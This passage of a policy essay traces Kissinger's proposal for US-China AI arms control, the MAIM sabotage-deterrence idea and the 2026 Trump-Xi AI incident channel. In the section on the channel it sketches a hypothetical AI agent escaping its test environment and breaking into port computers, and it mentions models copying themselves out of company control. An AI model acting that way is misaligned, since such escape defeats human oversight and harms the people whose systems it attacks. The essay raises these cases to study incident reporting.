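One reasonable reply is that the United States and its allies embargoed advanced technology to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, through a committee known as CoCom, and this did not prevent the ABM Treaty. But the Soviet Union already had the missiles it needed when it negotiated. With AI, Washington is withholding the same chips that an agreement would probably count. An equal limit on computing power would end the United States' lead, while a limit at current levels would keep China in second place. In *The National Insecurity of AI* (2024), Allison, who still favours talks, reports that American national security experts are almost unanimous that their country must stay ahead in AI, and he assumes that Xi has the same ambition for China.

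The controls may also make verification harder. Lamberth and Scharre pointed out that the controls give companies a reason to redesign chipmaking equipment to no longer depend on American technology, while China spends heavily on its own factories. Chips are easiest to track while a few firms make them all, and inspectors would need access to every additional factory outside that system.

A better reply is that some dangers do not depend on who is ahead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that leading American models had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Criminals could misuse either country's models against both, so each government has a reason to want the other's companies to be careful, even if it also wants them to lose.

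Events partly support this reply. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two governments were discussing a system of alerts about AI incidents, despite accusations of AI theft. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by late November the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, while Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies. The Strategist was too pessimistic if it meant that the controls would prevent all cooperation. But neither step limits how much computing power a country may use or what it may build, and The Strategist's doubts about such limits still look justified.

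### How much of the nuclear comparison survives

Some critics doubt that nuclear history is the right source of lessons for AI. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024), a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, reviews the dispute but does not address Kissinger's article. Sceptics say the comparison draws attention away from likelier problems, such as the failure of an AI system that runs a power grid or other infrastructure. AI is also easy to copy once developed, so a stigma against dangerous uses would have less practical support than the stigma against building nuclear weapons. Leaders who call AI an arms race may also make the race worse.

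McNamara still thinks parts of the history are useful, such as the Cold War idea of graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one country makes a voluntary concession and keeps pressing the others to match it. He suggests the European Union might start, since it is behind in AI and cares less about military advantage. Kissinger and Allison thought the world had perhaps five years to act, but McNamara notes that the NPT took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force.

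They had already warned in their article that history "is not a cookbook", and called the differences between AI and nuclear weapons at least as significant as the similarities. A year later Allison said the differences mattered more. He still rejected the view that talking to China about AI risks was futile, and his best example was the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents anyone without the right code from using a nuclear weapon. Once the United States had such locks, it was better off if the Soviet Union had them too.

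The strongest argument for Kissinger's proposal, which he called arms control, comes from nuclear safety, the part of the nuclear comparison that seems to carry over best to AI. The United States would be safer if Chinese companies kept criminals from stealing their most dangerous models, and China would be safer if American companies did the same. Neither side would have to count anything or give up a lead. The ABM Treaty is a worse precedent because it worked by protecting each side's ability to retaliate, and nobody has shown what the equivalent would be in AI.

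The lock also has limits, because it was designed to stop people from misusing a weapon, and Kissinger had pointed out in 2022 that nuclear weapons cannot decide to start themselves. The newsletter longwalls argues that arms control would have to treat AI models as possible agents in their own right. A promise between two governments does not restrain a system that neither controls, although they could agree to warn each other about one.

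Nuclear arms control has weakened since Kissinger recommended it as a model. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, and that the NPT's review conference ended that year without consensus. It considers the old treaty-based approach unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers", but suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear field may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons. Kissinger had hoped that the habits of nuclear diplomacy would help governments manage AI, but by 2026 some specialists hoped that diplomacy on AI would help nuclear arms control.

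### *Genesis*

Kissinger died on 29 November 2023, two weeks after Biden and Xi met in San Francisco and agreed to open government talks on AI. Wang Jisi thought Kissinger and Allison deserved part of the credit. This is plausible, but his only evidence is the timing and Kissinger's own efforts.

Kissinger's last book, *Genesis*, written with Schmidt and the technologist Craig Mundie, came out in November 2024. Its reviewers describe a broader work than the article. *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* (Coleman, 2025) emphasises the book's account of how AI could upset the balance of power among states, companies and individuals. The Spectator Australia's reviewer, in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI* (2025), finished it wondering whether the months before August 1914 had felt like this. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who takes the risks of AI seriously,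 was glad in *Book review* (2024) that the book lent authority to such concerns but found it frustrating to read.

None of these reviews of *Genesis* describes a new answer on verification or the chip controls. The Publishers Weekly review called the book "warmed-over". One of the fears the review singles out, that people will go back to accepting authority nobody can explain, is close to what Kissinger wrote in The Atlantic in 2018.

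## What Washington and Beijing did, from November 2023 to late 2026

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, a country estate south of San Francisco, a month after Kissinger and Allison's article appeared. They agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. They also restored the military contacts that China had cut off after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

### Geneva and Lima

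The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a senior foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. Each side explained how it was approaching AI risks. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. Sullivan and Wang Yi discussed a second round in August, but it had not happened when Biden left office in January 2025. The Geneva talks sound rather like the ambassadors' meetings in Warsaw that Kissinger had described, where each side stated its demands and the meeting ended.

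The presidents themselves got further at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said afterwards that both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had joined the United States in saying this. The statement addresses Kissinger's fear, expressed in 2022, that a machine might start a war based on its own perception of a threat.

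The statement added very little to US commitments, because the United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear posture review to keep a human "in the loop". Neither country can check what the other has built into its nuclear command system. The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. If a president learns from an AI system that missiles are on the way and that he has six minutes to respond, he still makes the decision, but he has to rely on the system for nearly all the information that matters.

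### The threat of sabotage

Eric Schmidt, who wrote two books with Kissinger, soon backed a different approach. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage could deter a race to superintelligence, which they defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

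Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that a country that built superintelligence first might dominate everyone else, or might lose control of the system, which could be just as bad for other countries. Its rivals would therefore try to stop it, and could do so because the most advanced AI depends on large data centres that are easy to find and hard to protect. They could begin with spying, go on to cyberattacks that secretly ruin training runs, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. A government that expects this has much less reason to race. The three men called the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and thought it already existed.

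MAIM is an attempt to find an AI equivalent of each side's ability to retaliate, which Kissinger and Allison's article lacked. Kissinger wanted two leaders who understood the danger to restrain themselves, and then to let their advisers build confidence. MAIM relies on fear, and in principle it could work between governments that never speak to each other. But the two approaches are compatible, since MAD gave the nuclear powers a reason to talk, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for governments to make clear which actions would lead to which responses.

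The main problem with MAIM is timing. Under MAD a country can safely wait, because enough of its missiles will survive an attack for it to retaliate. Under MAIM, a country that waits until its rival has superintelligence has probably waited too long. Governments often will not know how far a rival has got, so they have a reason to attack early, which is a form of crisis instability. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the theory requires. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not a better training method. So MAIM would probably need some of the dialogue that Kissinger wanted, if only to prevent attacks based on bad guesses.

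### The Beijing summit

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and spent much of that year in a trade war with China. In May 2026 he went to Beijing, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the trip, he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability".

The presidents used the phrase much more loosely than nuclear strategists do, and each meant something different by it. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, Trump was interested in opening China's market to American business, while Xi wanted a predictable relationship in which Washington did not get in the way of China's rise. Chip controls would be hard to reconcile with the relationship Xi wanted.

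*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists an agreement to improve communication on AI risks among the results of the Beijing summit and the later one in Washington. The details of the agreement came in September.

### The September talks and the Washington summit

On 4 September Reuters reported that the two governments were preparing to discuss AI safety in the middle of the month, with Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, leading the American side. The Chinese-language site 华侨网, in *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), repeated the report and included the foreign ministry's response, which said only that the two sides stayed in communication about AI. The talks took place, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two teams had discussed AI during their consultations on trade.

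It is simplest to treat Geneva as the first government talks on AI and the September 2026 talks, more than two years later, as the start of a second series. Some reports called the September talks the first on AI between the two countries, but Reuters said more carefully that they would be the first formal talks devoted to AI since Trump returned to office. At the Washington summit a few days after the September talks, the two governments set up a standing dialogue and said its "next exchange" would be in November, which suggests that they counted September as the first. But on 8 October, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue's first meeting would be, and the spokeswoman told the reporter to ask the responsible department. In November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) still presented the dialogue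 as new.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the presidents met, American officials announced plans for a line the two countries could use to alert each other to AI incidents. On the 25th, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that evening the White House announced that the two countries had established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and would set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed both the next day.

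Each government published its own statement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They are nearly identical, but the American one says the next exchange will occur "by November 2026" and the Chinese one says "in November 2026". The American statement also calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump dislikes the term artificial intelligence. The White House said Xi had agreed to the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement still says AI. The new name makes the American announcement sound more ambitious than it was. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is about AI in general, and its name does not show that the governments discussed superintelligence in the sense Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang meant.

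The official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts the AI dialogue and the AI incident channel seventh of eight. According to the list, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That memorandum may matter as much as the AI items in reducing the danger that worried Kissinger most, a small clash that neither government can stop.

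Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said in Washington that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). It is therefore a little surprising that the United States proposed the incident line, but a warning system does not restrict what American companies may build, so Trump could accept it without accepting regulation. Xi's position did not commit him to much either. He named no measure to keep AI under human control, and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said only that the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue well and to prevent misuse of AI together, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

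### What the channel leaves open

Bessent gave the fullest account of the plans on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the dialogue would cover assessing advanced models before companies deploy them and keeping humans in charge of them. The channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said what would count as serious, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

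The channel's usefulness depends on these details. Suppose an AI agent run by an American company escapes its test environment and breaks into computers at a Chinese port. The company might notice first, and would have to tell Washington before Washington could tell Beijing. American officials would then have to decide whether the break-in was serious enough to report, knowing that a warning would embarrass the company and might reveal what its model could do. If they did report it, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. Without rules agreed beforehand, people with good reasons to keep quiet would be making each of these decisions in a hurry.

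The United States and the Soviet Union had faced a similar problem. Their 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, signed while Kissinger was national security adviser, required each to notify the other of certain events if they could create a risk of war. These were accidental or unauthorised incidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and the detection of unidentified objects by a missile warning system. Urgent messages were to go over the hotline that had linked Washington and Moscow since 1963. A "serious AI incident" is harder to define, since a model can do harm in many more ways than a warhead can, but Washington and Beijing could begin with a short list of incidents, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control or attacking critical infrastructure.

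A crisis line also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China refused. Kelly and colleagues are right that the two countries need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis, because a line that officials have never used is unlikely to work well in an emergency.

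The November round of the dialogue had not yet taken place on 17 November, and it is not clear whether it went ahead later or what it produced. Trade talks were moving faster. Ng reports that the new US-China Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and that its working group on agriculture was due to meet for the first time soon.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain "under human control". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of strategic stability. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says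 that the presidents also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. The Chinese account does not mention guardrails, and BigGo's report alone is weak evidence for such an important agreement.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is much broader than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. For example, a warship's defences may fire automatically at incoming missiles because no sailor could react in time. The captain who switched the system on that morning was involved in a sense, but he did not choose the target. Both supporters and opponents of restricting such systems could accept Bessent's wording.

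This account comes from the American side. Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention military AI, although Xi's phrase about human control could cover it. Udinmwen noted that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

When Vladimir Putin joined the two presidents in Shenzhen, the three declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits now. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

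### Kissinger's proposals and what became of them

Kissinger's first request was for the American and Chinese presidents to talk about AI, which they did within weeks of his article and again under Trump. Wang Jisi gave him and Allison part of the credit for the San Francisco meeting. The steps taken in 2026 also resemble some of his ideas, but this is weak evidence that he influenced them, since many other people wanted Washington and Beijing to talk about AI. It is not known whether the presidents were as open with each other in private as he had recommended.

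Kissinger also wanted a small group of advisers in direct contact with each other. The AI dialogue comes fairly close, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads it for the Americans, and its September session was part of the trade consultations. This arrangement helps in one way, because Trump listens to Bessent and Bessent has many reasons to meet his Chinese counterparts. But a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks as well. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, though BigGo reports that the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it.

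The September list of outcomes does not include the advisory group of American and Chinese scientists. That is a pity, because scientists are the most likely to produce a workable definition of a serious incident.

There has been some progress on testing. Kissinger and Allison wanted the United States to require tests before release, and Bessent's agenda with China includes assessing models before deployment. Discussing how to assess models is still some way from requiring it, but the two governments could learn from each other on this subject without either giving up a lead.

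Kissinger told The Economist that the two countries should discuss limits on military AI. They have done so twice at the highest level, in Lima and in Shenzhen, and agreed on a principle each time. Neither principle limits the number or type of weapons either country may build, and neither includes a means of verification. Kissinger might not have minded this much at first, since he wanted restraint to begin without a formal announcement, but nobody outside the two governments can confirm unannounced restraint.

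An international AI agency like the IAEA, a longer-term goal for Kissinger and Allison, looks further away than it did in 2023. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The agency would need such rules to enforce, so it is very unlikely while Trump is president.
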